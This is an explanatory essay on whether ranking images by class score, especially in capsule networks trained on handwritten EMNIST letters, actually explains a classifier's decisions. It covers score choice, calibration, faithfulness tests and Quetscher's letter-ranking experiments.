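# Ranking images by class score as a test of whether a classifier's internal representation explains its decisions

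## What an image ranking is and what it is supposed to test

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and rabbit. For each image, it computes a number for every class, called the class score, and a higher score means a stronger association between the image and the class. In everyday use only the highest score matters, because it determines the label. But a hundred photographs labeled "cat" will usually have a hundred different cat scores, so we can rank them from the highest score to the lowest. Some researchers have taken a sensible ranking, together with a readable picture of what the classifier stored about each image, as evidence that they can explain the classifier's decisions.

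Explaining those decisions is hard because of what lies between the pixels and the scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case without this difficulty, a linear score:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

Here I is the image as a list of pixel values, w_c is a list of weights for class c, and b_c is a constant. The weights are enough to explain the score because each one determines how strongly its pixel affects it, and a pixel with a weight near zero has almost no effect. Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which have no such list. The pixels pass through many layers of calculation, each using the numbers from the layer before, so the final score depends on the pixels in a complicated, non-linear way. The numbers in between make up the network's internal representation, and each one is called a unit. In the pet classifier, one unit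 might take a high value whenever a photograph contains a pointed ear, while another responds to a mixture of shapes and textures that has no name. The network learns these units from labelled examples during training, rather than having them designed by hand.

### A question from image search

Quetscher (2021), in *Investigation of Capsule Networks Regarding the Explainability of Search Engine Rankings*, a master's thesis at Bochum University of Applied Sciences, defined an image ranking as an arrangement of images by their affiliation to one class, with the images the model associates most with that class at the top. As the title suggests, the motive was practical. Search engines depend on the order of their results, and an image search could use a classifier to produce that order, for example by sorting pictures for the keyword "cat" by their cat scores. Such a search would be transparent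 if people could follow why one picture comes before another.

She was dissatisfied with the explanation tools of the time. Most of them highlight the region of an image that mattered for the label, which is often not the region a person would choose. In one published example she discusses, the region that was enough for the label "beagle" included a piece of the ground, while the dog's body made no difference. She therefore turned to a capsule network, which keeps a separate group of numbers for each class. A second network can redraw the image from these numbers. She trained it on handwritten letters, ranked test images of each letter by score, and used the redrawn pictures to explain the order.

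In 2022, Quetscher, Kaufmann and Frochte published a conference paper, *Investigation of Capsule Networks Regarding their Potential of Explainability and Image Rankings*, funded by the German association SUMA e.V. and public money. It restated the definition of an image ranking as the order of images by predicted class probability, and defined explainability as the reasons that led to an AI system's decision. This is a demanding standard for a ranking, which can look right to everyone who inspects it without giving any reasons.

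### Two scores, two orders

"Class score" can mean more than one number, and the choice can turn a ranking upside down. In the standard design, which Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, describe, the last layer produces one unrestricted number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z_1, …, z_n into positive numbers that add up to one:

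softmax probability of class c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

Within one image both numbers pick the same winner. Across images they can disagree. Take two photographs whose rabbit logits are too low to matter:

| Photograph | Cat logit | Dog logit | Softmax probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.73 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.99 |

Photograph A ranks higher by logit, but photograph B ranks higher by softmax probability. With only two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between their logits, which is 1 for A and 5 for B. Photograph A might show a cat and a dog in good light, and B a lone cat in the dark. Someone searching for "cat" could reasonably want either one first.

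There are arguments for using either the logit or the softmax probability. Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they computed artificial images that maximise a class score, because a softmax probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to focus only on the class in question. Similarly, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that when a probability drops, the image may contain less evidence for the class, or a different class may have become more likely. In favour of the probability, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives the example of a photograph with a tiger cat and a boxer dog. A standard method for highlighting the regions behind a score also highlighted the boxer when applied to the tiger-cat logit, but not when applied to the softmax probability, because the softmax version in effect subtracts the regions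 that support the other classes.

Lerma and Lucas raise another problem that affects rankings. Adding the same number t to every logit of an image multiplies each term in the softmax formula by exp(t), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. If both logits of photograph B rise by 5, to 11 and 6, its probability of "cat" is still 0.99 and its label is still "cat", but it now ranks above A by logit too. The usual training procedure depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does not directly fix the amount added to every logit. Two networks could therefore agree on every probability for every image and still produce different logit rankings, which means that a network's decisions alone do not determine its logit ranking.

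Any statement that a model "ranks images well" has to specify the score used, and the softmax probability is not necessarily the better one. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) compared more than 20 ways of computing a confidence value from the logits to decide which predictions to trust and which to withhold. The comparison covered 84 classifiers trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. For 58 of them, some other value did considerably better than the largest softmax probability, and the method that performed best overall did not use softmax. Capsule networks produce another kind of score, which lies between 0 and 1 like a probability but need not add up to one across the classes.

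### Rank correlation and calibration

To compare two orders of the same images, say the classifier's and a person's, researchers use a rank correlation. It runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for one order that reverses the other. The most common version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between the two places of each item and, for n items without ties, computes

1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

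If a person ranks four photographs in the same order as the classifier, except that she swaps the top two, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation uses only the order of the photographs, so the size of the gap between first and second place has no effect.

A classifier is calibrated if the values of its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the photographs it gives a cat probability of 0.8 show cats. *CalArena* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of calibration, which requires only the top class's probability to be right, from a strict form, which requires the probabilities of all classes to be right together. It notes that even very accurate models often give unreliable probabilities. Earlier studies found neural networks overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image classifiers tend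 to be underconfident on images like those they were trained on. A more accurate network can also be less well calibrated. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly with an average calibration error of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer labelled 81.8% correctly with an error of 0.038.

A classifier can rank images well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. If its cat probabilities are calibrated, squaring them keeps the photographs in the same order, but the probabilities no longer match how often the photographs show cats. Conversely, if a third of all photographs show cats, a program that gives every photograph a cat probability of one third is perfectly calibrated for that class but does not rank the photographs.

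Quetscher and colleagues supported their rankings partly with a calibration plot, in which images with higher scores for a letter were more often that letter. This is good evidence that the score separates members of a class from non-members. It is weaker evidence for the order within a ranking whose images all belong to the same class, because the plot contains no information about which of two Bs is the better one.

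### Three claims

The argument from rankings to explanations runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The score orders the images sensibly.
2. The internal representation holds information that matches this order.
3. That information is why the model scored the images as it did.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose the clearest photographs of cats in a collection mostly show them on a sofa, and the pet classifier has learned to rely on sofas to identify cats. The first claim is true, because the top-ranked photographs will look like excellent examples of cats. The classifier's representation may also contain the shape of the ears, which could help it tell dogs from rabbits, and the ears will be sharpest in those same top-ranked photographs. In that case the second claim is also true. The third is false, because the cat score came from the sofa.

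Quetscher acknowledges that one could argue that the network does not actually use the features in the redrawn pictures. She replies that a second network can still recover them after several layers of processing, so the first network must have stored them. This reply is sound for the second claim but does not support the third, because a network may store a great deal that has no effect on a particular score.

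### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is called plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it states what the model's decision in fact depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the two clearly for programs that process language, and their argument applies to images with little change. They point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Human approval, even from many people, therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

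They illustrate this with an invented system that highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation. The explanations would be useful but still false, since the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

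Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that when builders call a model interpretable by design, that claim should be tested like any other. The warning applies to capsule networks. Quetscher and colleagues call their explanations trustworthy because the score and the redrawn picture come from the same group of numbers. This is a reason to expect some connection between the two, but they can depend on different aspects of those numbers.

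Researchers disagree about how strict to be about faithfulness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until there is a ground truth to check it against. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable because every explanation simplifies, so they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Their position seems more workable, though it depends on having good tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can only measure it indirectly, using measures that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

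### Why changing the image is stronger evidence

A correlation between the score and something in the representation cannot settle the third claim, because the two may have a common cause. In the pet example, clear photographs had both high scores and sharp ears. A better test is to change one thing in the image and see whether the score changes. If the cat score stays the same when the ears are covered but falls when the sofa is covered, the score depended on the sofa and not the ears.

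Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, applied this kind of test to image classifiers with built-in explanations. These models divide a photograph of a bird into regions, such as the head or a wing, and output how much evidence each region contributed to the label. The researchers replaced a region's pixels with the average colour, a blurred copy or random noise, and measured how much evidence the model still attributed to that region. In five existing models, between 62% and 108% of it remained, even though the original explanations looked sensible. This happens because the models are built on vision transformers, a type of network that mixes information from all over the image at every layer, so the numbers stored at the wing's position soon also reflect the rest of the bird and the background. In terms of the three claims, the numbers at the wing did hold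 information about the class, but most of it came from elsewhere in the image.

They also compared each region's reported contribution with the actual effect of removing it. The rank correlation was at most 0.34 for the existing models and 0.94 for their own model, which computes the evidence for each region from that region's pixels alone. Separate processing does not ensure a high correlation, however. Another model, SOP, also processes its groups of features separately and kept only 12% to 20% of the evidence after a removal, but the rank correlation between its reported contributions and the measured effects was only 0.04.

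Tests by removal also have weaknesses. Jacovi and Goldberg note that these tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently. If ears and whiskers each suffice for a high cat score, covering either one alone leaves the score high, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. The result also depends on what replaces the missing part, since a flat patch of colour on a bird is itself an unusual input. For PDiscoFormer, one of the models that Tomczyk and colleagues examined, 66% of the evidence remained when they filled the region with the average colour and 108% when they blurred it.

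## How a capsule network gets a class score and a picture from the same vector

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) described the capsule network that Quetscher later trained on letters. They built it to recognise handwritten digits and grouped its units into capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. They wanted the length to represent the probability that a certain shape is present in the image, and the direction to represent the shape's properties, such as size, slant or stroke thickness. The last layer has one class capsule per digit. The length of that capsule's vector is the digit's class score, and a decoder redraws the image from the same vector.

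Quetscher and colleagues kept this design but used 26 class capsules, one for each letter. An input might be a white handwritten B on a black square of 28 by 28 pixels.

### From pixels to votes

The first two layers are convolutional. They slide small filters across their input and compute how well each filter matches each patch. The first layer has 256 filters of 9 by 9 pixels. Each filter fits at 20 positions along each side of a 28 by 28 pixel image, so the layer produces 256 grids of 20 by 20 numbers. The second layer also has 256 filters of this size but moves them two positions at a time, so it produces 256 grids of 6 by 6 numbers.

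The network then groups these 9,216 numbers into 1,152 capsules of eight numbers each, with 32 capsules at each of the 36 grid positions. One capsule might respond to a vertical stroke and another to a closed loop, although nobody assigns them these roles. Each capsule depends, through the two layers of filters, on a patch of 17 by 17 pixels, which is more than a third of the image.

For each small capsule i and each letter j, the network multiplies the capsule's eight numbers u_i by a learned table of weights W_ij. The result is a vector of 16 numbers, known as a vote:

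û_(j|i) = W_ij u_i

If capsule i responds to a loop, its vote for B describes the B that would contain the loop, including the letter's size and slant. Each image produces 29,952 votes, one from each of the 1,152 small capsules for each of the 26 letters.

### Routing by agreement

The class capsule for B should be long if many votes describe the same B. A procedure called routing by agreement therefore gives more weight to votes that match the overall result. It works as follows:

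1. Set a number b_ij to zero for every small capsule i and every letter j.
2. Turn these numbers into weights with the softmax formula, c_ij = exp(b_ij) / (exp(b_i1) + … + exp(b_i26)). The 26 weights of each small capsule add up to one, so each weight starts at 1/26.
3. For each letter, add up the weighted votes to get a total s_j, then rescale s_j to a length below 1 to get the class capsule v_j.
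4. Add the dot product of v_j and û_(j|i) to b_ij. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results, so it is large when both are long and point the same way.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds, and the 26-letter network uses three as well.

In a toy network with two small capsules and two letters, B and H, each vote is a pair of numbers. Both capsules vote (1, 0) for B. For H, one votes (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0), so the votes cancel out.

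| Round | Weight on each vote for B | Length of the total for B | Length of capsule B | Length of capsule H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

All four votes have the same length, so B wins only because its votes agree. The extra rounds then increase its lead.

The weights of each small capsule add up to one, so each letter's score also depends on the other letters. If the capsule for a vertical stroke gives more weight to H, less remains for B, and the B score can fall even though the votes for B are unchanged. Capsule length is like a softmax probability in this respect.

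The original results suggest that routing mattered more for hard images than for easy ones. With one round, all weights stay equal and the network averages the votes. On single digits, going from one round to three lowered the error rate from 0.29% to 0.25% with the decoder, but made no real difference without it (0.34% against 0.35%). On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the error rate fell from 7.5% to 5.2%. Sabour and colleagues hoped that routing would assemble whole objects from their parts, but Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, found no such part-whole hierarchy in the networks they trained.

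What the weights mean also depends on the implementation. In her thesis, Quetscher averaged the routing numbers over a batch of images, saved them and loaded them again for later images, so the weights for one image also depended on other images. The 2022 paper went back to starting the routing numbers at zero for every image.

### From the total to the class score

Step 3 uses a formula called the squashing function, which keeps the direction of the total and changes only its length. A total of length s becomes a class capsule of length

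s² / (1 + s²)

Lengths of 0.5, 1 and 3 become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The result never reaches 1 and grows more slowly as it approaches it. To raise a score from 0.90 to 0.95, the length of the total must grow from 3 to about 4.4, and a score of 0.99 requires a length of almost 10. The function never changes the order of two images, but at high scores it turns large differences in length into small differences in score.

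The choice of function is partly a matter of convenience. Mitterreiter and colleagues used 1 − exp(−s) because it responds better to small inputs, which helps when a network has several capsule layers. With this function, a total of length 3 gives a score of 0.95 instead of 0.90. The choice changes the scores but not the order of a given set of totals, which is another reason not to read a capsule length directly as a probability.

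In *CapsNets Continuing the Convolutional Quest*, Diefenbacher, Frost and colleagues (2019) used capsule networks to find rare events in images of simulated particle collisions. They treated the capsule lengths as scores rather than probabilities because the lengths need not add up to one. They considered two scores, the length of the capsule for the wanted event alone and that length minus the lengths of the capsules for other events. They used the difference by default, but the single length did better in one comparison.

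Images of letters can also be ranked by one class score or by the difference between two. Suppose one image scores 0.8 for B and 0.6 for H, while another scores 0.7 for B and 0.1 for H. The first ranks higher by B score, but the second ranks higher by the difference. Quetscher and colleagues ranked images by the length of one class capsule, so an image could be near the top for B while also looking much like an H.

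### The untrained order above 0.9

During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty called the margin loss. For each letter k it is

L_k = T_k max(0, 0.9 − length_k)² + 0.5 (1 − T_k) max(0, length_k − 0.1)²

where T_k is 1 if the image shows letter k and 0 otherwise. The formula sets a target of at least 0.9 for the true letter and at most 0.1 for every other letter. If the B has a B score of 0.7 and an H score of 0.3, and all other scores are below 0.1, the penalty is 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.06. The factor 0.5 keeps the many absent classes from shrinking all capsules early in training. Using a separate penalty for each class also allows an image to contain more than one digit.

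If one B scores 0.92 and another 0.97, both have reached the target and the penalty for their B scores is zero. Training therefore does not push the network to lengthen either capsule further or to rank one above the other. Their order may still look sensible, but it is a by-product of weights adjusted for other purposes, including the decoder's task of redrawing images. By contrast, the usual loss for softmax classifiers keeps falling as the probability of the true class approaches one.

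Quetscher points out that lengthening a vector beyond 0.9 does not reduce the loss, and uses this to explain why the vector lengths for her test images stop increasing shortly above that value. Even so, her ranking scale for the letter A runs from 0.99 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01, so a third of its values are at or above 0.9.

Scores below 0.9 are more clearly connected to training, but the network wasn't trained to rank images there either. The labels only distinguish Bs from other letters, and the loss pushes the score of every B towards the same target, whether the letter is neat or messy. A score of 0.5 means the network didn't reach that target for the image. Unusual handwriting is a plausible reason, so the ranking may well put neat letters first, but it could equally reflect which styles of B were common in the training images.

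### The decoder and masking

Masking sets all the numbers in the 26 class capsules to zero except the 16 for one chosen letter. The decoder receives the result as a single list of 416 numbers. Its three layers, with 512, 1,024 and 784 units, turn the list into brightness values for the 784 pixels of a new image. During training, the chosen letter is always the true one. Afterwards, a researcher can choose any letter and see the image the decoder produces from its capsule.

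The position of the numbers is enough to determine which letter the decoder should draw, because the numbers for B always occupy the same 16 places in the list. The values have to supply the other details, such as how wide or slanted this particular B is.

Sabour and colleagues trained the decoder by summing the squared differences between the original and redrawn pixels, multiplying the sum by 0.0005 and adding the result to the margin loss. Quetscher and colleagues list a weight of 0.392, applied to the average over the pixels rather than the sum. The two weights are equivalent because each image has 784 pixels, and 784 × 0.0005 = 0.392. If every redrawn pixel were off by 0.1, the decoder would add only about 0.004 to the loss, whereas a score of 0.7 for the true letter would add 0.04.

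Although its loss has a low weight, the decoder determines much of what the class capsules contain. The margin loss depends only on the capsules' lengths, so alone it does little to make the network store stroke thickness in a capsule's direction. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) explain in *DARCCC* that the training signal from the decoder forces the capsule to capture a lot of information about the image. The decoder also improved classification. With it and three rounds of routing, the network reached an error rate of 0.25% on single digits, compared with 0.39% for an ordinary convolutional network.

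This combination of routing, the margin loss and a decoder is still in use, for example in *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026), which applies it to recognising fruit in photographs. Large collections of photographs have been harder for capsule networks. Mitterreiter and colleagues reported that the best one had reached only 60% accuracy on ImageNet by 2023, when other networks exceeded 90%.

### Changing one number at a time

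To find out what the numbers in a class capsule represent, Sabour and colleagues computed the capsule for a digit, changed one of its 16 numbers and passed the altered vector to the decoder. They varied each number by up to 0.25 in either direction, in steps of 0.05. Changing one number made the strokes thicker or thinner, while changing others affected the scale, width or slant of the whole digit. Some numbers affected only part of the digit, such as the length of the upper stroke of a 6 or, separately, the size of its loop. In almost every class, one number represented the width of the digit.

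This made capsules look explainable, because people could see how changing a number altered the picture and name the number accordingly. Masking also helped explain an error in which the network mistook a 5 for a 3. The decoder drew a 5 from the capsule for 5 and a 3 from the capsule for 3, and the two pictures showed how the same strokes could pass for either digit. Quetscher and colleagues later based their explanations of letter rankings on masking, because the meanings of single numbers differ from class to class and are tedious to work out.

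In *iCaps*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020) accept that class capsules are interpretable to some extent, but point out that the vector also contains information irrelevant to the classification and that a single concept can occupy several of its numbers. Their model stores the irrelevant details in a separate vector, and they trained it so that swapping these details between two images should leave the class scores unchanged. It was more accurate than an earlier capsule network on photographs of faces (98.4% versus 97.4%) but less accurate on house numbers (92.0% versus 97.1%).

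### The case for a shared vector

The designers argue that a picture drawn from the winning capsule can be used to check what the network has recognised. Frosst and colleagues tested this with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. If such an image of a 6 gets the label 1, the decoder draws something closer to a 1, which doesn't match the input. Their method flags an image when the difference between the input and the drawn picture exceeds a threshold, set so that 5% of genuine images are also flagged. It detected many attacks on images of digits and clothing. Attackers could evade it by also reducing this difference, but they usually had to make the image actually resemble the wrong class.

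This is good evidence that the picture contains information about the class the network chose, but a good match doesn't establish why the score was high. The method also worked on ordinary convolutional networks after Frosst and colleagues divided each network's last hidden layer into one group of units per class and added a decoder.

The score uses only the length of the vector, whereas the decoder uses all 16 numbers. Suppose a class capsule has a length of 0.9 and one of its numbers is 0.2. Changing that number to −0.2 leaves the score at 0.9, because 0.2 and −0.2 have the same square, but it could make the redrawn letter thinner or more slanted. Raising it to 0.45 would increase the score to 0.99. In the 2017 experiment, researchers showed how such changes affected the picture but did not report their effect on the score. If the design worked perfectly, thickness and slant would affect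 only the vector's direction and could not explain the score. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a letter's score is linked to the quality of its picture, even though both come from the same vector.

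## What the rankings of handwritten letters found

Quetscher measured this link twice, first alone for her thesis and then with Kaufmann and Frochte for the 2022 paper. Both studies used EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (*EMNIST*, 2017) made it from forms that census employees and high-school students had filled in, scaling each character until it almost filled its square image.

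| | Thesis (2021) | Conference paper (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12, capitals only | 26, capital and small letters together |
| Training images | 16,384 in total | 4,800 per letter |
| Test images per letter | 256 | 800 |
| Test accuracy | 97% | about 92% to 95% during training |

The thesis covered 12 letters, A, B, C, E, K, N, O, Q, R, S, X and Z, which Quetscher chose for their variety of shapes. This made the task easier than the full alphabet, because the set included none of the pairs that most often competed for the same image in 2022: I and L, G and Q, and U and V.

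In the thesis, Quetscher compared the redrawn pictures with the ranked images. At scores of 0.85 and above, the pictures closely resembled the originals, but they were smoother and lacked details such as an unusually long or short line. She concluded that the network tends to learn a generalised version of each letter, probably because its large filters blur small features together.

### Higher scores, clearer pictures

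To test the link on all the images, she decoded each one from the capsule of its true letter and compared the result with the original. The measure was structural similarity (SSIM):

SSIM = (2μ_1μ_2 + c_1)(2σ_12 + c_2) / ((μ_1² + μ_2² + c_1)(σ_1² + σ_2² + c_2))

Here μ_1 and μ_2 are the average brightness of the two images, σ_1² and σ_2² are the variances of their pixels, and σ_12 is the covariance, which is high when both images are bright in the same places. The small constants c_1 and c_2 prevent division by a number near zero. Identical images get a value of 1.

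In the thesis, plots for the 12 letters showed that longer capsules went with more similar pictures. Quetscher and colleagues measured this relationship in 2022 and found a positive correlation between capsule length and SSIM for every letter, from 0.53 for I to 0.91 for V. They used Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points of a plot follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in picture quality that such a line accounts for, which is 83% for V but only 28% for I. A rank correlation would have suited the purpose better, since a ranking depends only on order.

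They took the correlation as support for the idea that a longer vector stores more features of the letter and therefore gives a clearer picture. That may be right, but SSIM also falls when a picture is merely too dark, and they observed that low scores produce faint pictures. If the decoder draws a B with the right shape but half the brightness of the original, the brightness part of the formula, ignoring the constants, is 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The other part is also 0.8, so the SSIM is 0.64 even though every stroke is in place. Some of the correlation could therefore come from shorter vectors giving the decoder smaller numbers. Comparing the pictures again at equal brightness would show how much, but neither study did this.

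The link also has exceptions. One C in the thesis scored 0.51 but produced a clearly worse picture than another C that scored 0.38. Quetscher attributes this to the decoder having learned to draw from certain combinations of numbers, so a long vector with an unfamiliar combination can give a worse picture than a short vector with a familiar one. This seems plausible, and it means that picture quality partly reflects how closely a vector resembles the combinations the decoder learned to draw from.

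Quetscher and colleagues made their calibration plot by treating each test image as 26 yes-or-no questions, one per letter. The curve rose steadily but departed from perfect calibration. Because 25 of the 26 questions for each image are about wrong letters, the curve is mainly evidence about how well the classifier tells letters apart.

### Eleven Bs

For their main example, Quetscher and colleagues chose eleven test images of the letter B with scores ranging from 0.95 to 0.11. They decoded each image from the capsule for B and again from the longest capsule among the other letters. *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks* (2018) used a similar method and shows misclassified digits redrawn from the capsules for the predicted digit, the runner-up and the true digit. The true digit was the runner-up in all but one of these examples.

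| Place | B score | Strongest other letter | Its score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | H | 0.13 | B |
| 2 | 0.85 | O | 0.24 | B |
| 3 | 0.75 | O | 0.15 | B |
| 4 | 0.65 | D | 0.35 | B |
| 5 | 0.55 | H | 0.42 | B |
| 6 | 0.46 | H | 0.59 | H |
| 7 | 0.36 | O | 0.21 | B |
| 8 | 0.29 | H | 0.23 | B |
| 9 | 0.21 | H | 0.81 | H |
| 10 | 0.18 | Z | 0.72 | Z |
| 11 | 0.11 | G | 0.74 | G |

The pictures from the B capsule become fainter down the list, and the order looks mostly reasonable. But the network labels the sixth image H and the seventh and eighth B, so a search for "B" that used this score would list an image labeled H above two correctly labeled B. If we subtract the highest score among the other classes from the B score, the sixth image gets −0.13 and moves below the other two, which get 0.15 and 0.06.

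Quetscher and colleagues also consider the sixth and ninth images the best examples of an explanation. Each could be a small b with a piece missing at the bottom, or a small h. Decoding from both capsules gives a picture for each reading, which helps a person understand how the network could have chosen either letter. However, they note that the decoder tends to restore missing parts of a letter. If the B picture contains a stroke missing from the handwritten image, that stroke cannot have been a reason for the B score.

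They also decoded both capsules together and found that each letter affected the combined picture more when the two lengths were close. In their view, two lengths between 0.30 and 0.80 often indicate an ambiguous image. They report that the letter in the rival picture is always recognisable when the rival scores above 0.80 and sometimes recognisable below that. Only one of the eleven rivals scores above 0.80, so this example gives little support for a threshold there.

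An image can score high for both the right letter and a wrong one. Quetscher states in her thesis that no image produced two capsules with lengths of at least 0.7, but her table for A includes an image that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 for A and 0.71 for N. A ranking by the A capsule alone would place this image beside other As with similar scores for A but much lower scores for other letters.

### Why I and L compete

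To find out which letters the network tends to mix up, Quetscher and colleagues recorded the highest-scoring wrong letter for every test image. That letter was L for 622 of the 800 images of I, and it was I for 599 of the 800 images of L. These counts can include correctly classified images as well as errors. For example, an I with an I score of 0.9 and an L score of 0.1 adds to the 622 if every other letter scores below 0.1.

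The likely reason is the handwriting itself. The 2022 study used a version of EMNIST that puts capital and small letters in the same class, so the class L contains small l's that look like a capital I. Scaling each character to fill the square also removes differences in size that might have helped tell letters apart. Cohen and colleagues had already found that their own classifier, which was not a capsule network, confused I and L most often, followed by G and Q. G and Q were also the second pair for the capsule network, with G the strongest wrong letter for 349 images of Q and Q the strongest wrong letter for 275 images of G.

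Studies that counted errors found the same problem. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) tested an ordinary network that worked from the edges in each image, and reports 187 Is labelled L and 221 Ls labelled I. *Assessing Capsule Networks With Biased Data* (2019) found that capsule networks trained on ten letters labelled 30.3% of Is as L and 25% of Ls as I. Researchers still use these letters to study such mix-ups, as in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026). The competition between I and L is therefore good evidence that the class scores respond to the shapes of the letters, but it reveals little about capsules in particular.

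Quetscher and colleagues think it also explains why the correlation between score and picture quality was low for these two letters. This makes sense for a plain vertical stroke. The decoder can easily draw one from the I capsule, so the picture may be good even when much of the support goes to L and the I score is low. They did not test this explanation, though they could have recomputed the correlation without the images in which another letter also scored high.

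### Turning an R into a K

Quetscher also edited images by hand, which is a better way to find out what a score depends on than examining unchanged images and their scores. In her thesis, she made three series of eight images, each starting with a test image of one letter and ending with a test image of another. She chose the pairs K and R, C and O, and A and N because these letters often competed, although K and X competed more often than either of the last two pairs.

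The series from R to K gave these scores:

| Image | R score | Change | K score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original R) | 0.91 | | 0.07 | |
| 2 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.12 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.18 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.41 | +0.23 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.54 | +0.13 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.20 | 0.78 | +0.24 |
| 8 (original K) | 0.18 | −0.36 | 0.90 | +0.12 |

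Quetscher reports that every letter in the three series has a threshold, a single step at which its score rises or falls by at least 0.3. This is true of five of the six letters. In one series, C falls by 0.41 and O rises by 0.52 from the fourth image to the fifth. In another, N falls by 0.44 and A rises by 0.47 from the second image to the third. R falls by 0.36 at the last step of its series, but K never rises by more than about 0.25 in a single step.

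She inferred which strokes mattered from what changed at these steps. For K, she pointed to the step from image 4 to image 5, where the arc of the R becomes narrower. For R, she pointed to the last step, which removes a small connection between the vertical line and the upward stroke. An O seemed to need a closed circle that was bright enough, and an N a tall enough line on the right. For A, the upside-down V seemed to matter more than the crossbar. She suggested this was because the upper part of a B resembles that of an A, but she did not test this.

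The scores support some of these inferences better than others. The K score rises slightly more between images 6 and 7 than at the step she chose, and the label also changes from R to K between those images. The small connection removed at the last step therefore cannot have decided the label, even if it supported the R score. She also concludes that the two letters of a pair have their thresholds at different images, which would help to identify ambiguous letters, but in two of her three series both letters' scores change most at the same step.

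In the 2022 paper, Quetscher and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new series of eleven images, again from R to K. The scores changed much more abruptly this time. Between the sixth and seventh images, the R score fell from 0.91 to 0.32 and the K score rose from 0.48 to 0.91. They inferred that the line at the top of the letter counted for or against K, and that the loop's connection had to be strong enough for R. Between the fifth and sixth images, the R score rose from 0.71 to 0.91, although the letter was supposed to become less like an R. They assume that the sixth image happened to resemble the network's generalised R more closely than the fifth.

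These experiments are stronger evidence than the rankings, but the two studies include only four hand-drawn series between them. Neither study reports how many pixels changed at each step, so a large jump could reflect a large edit. A step can also change several features at once. Researchers could check whether the top line matters for K by removing only that line from many images and comparing the effect with that of removing an equally long piece elsewhere.

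Quetscher and colleagues found the decisive strokes by comparing the handwritten images with the scores. The decoded pictures illustrated the change, but the method would work without them on any classifier that outputs a score for each letter.

### The argument for trusting the pictures

Quetscher and colleagues conclude that their explanations are highly trustworthy, because the same capsules produce both the score and the picture, and a higher score usually comes with a clearer picture. They consider this shared source an advantage over methods that highlight regions of an image after a network has made its decision. They also say they could explain which areas of an image the network had misrecognised.

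Quetscher was more cautious in the thesis, where she found no relation between score and picture quality when she decoded all the capsules together, without masking. She attributes this to the pictures of other letters mixing with the picture of the true one. In one example, an image with an A score of 0.90 also had an O score of 0.25, and an arc from the O picture appeared at the top of the combined picture. The picture from the A capsule alone did not contain the arc.

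The picture may instead be poor only because capsules were masked during training, so the decoder was not trained on full sets of them. In either case, the link that Quetscher and colleagues rely on holds for one selected part of the representation, but she did not find it for the class capsules as a whole.

Her other admission, which matters more for explaining the network's decisions, is that the decoded fragments are understandable but it remains unclear why the network classified them as a particular wrong letter. One K in her thesis had a K score of 0.87 and a C score of 0.62. A small line at its upper right appeared in the picture from the C capsule but not in the one from the K capsule. This suggests that the line contributed to the C score, but does not explain why a line on a K should count in favour of a C. Quetscher suspected that the answer lay in the convolutional layers, which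 process the image before it reaches the capsules and which the decoder does not display.

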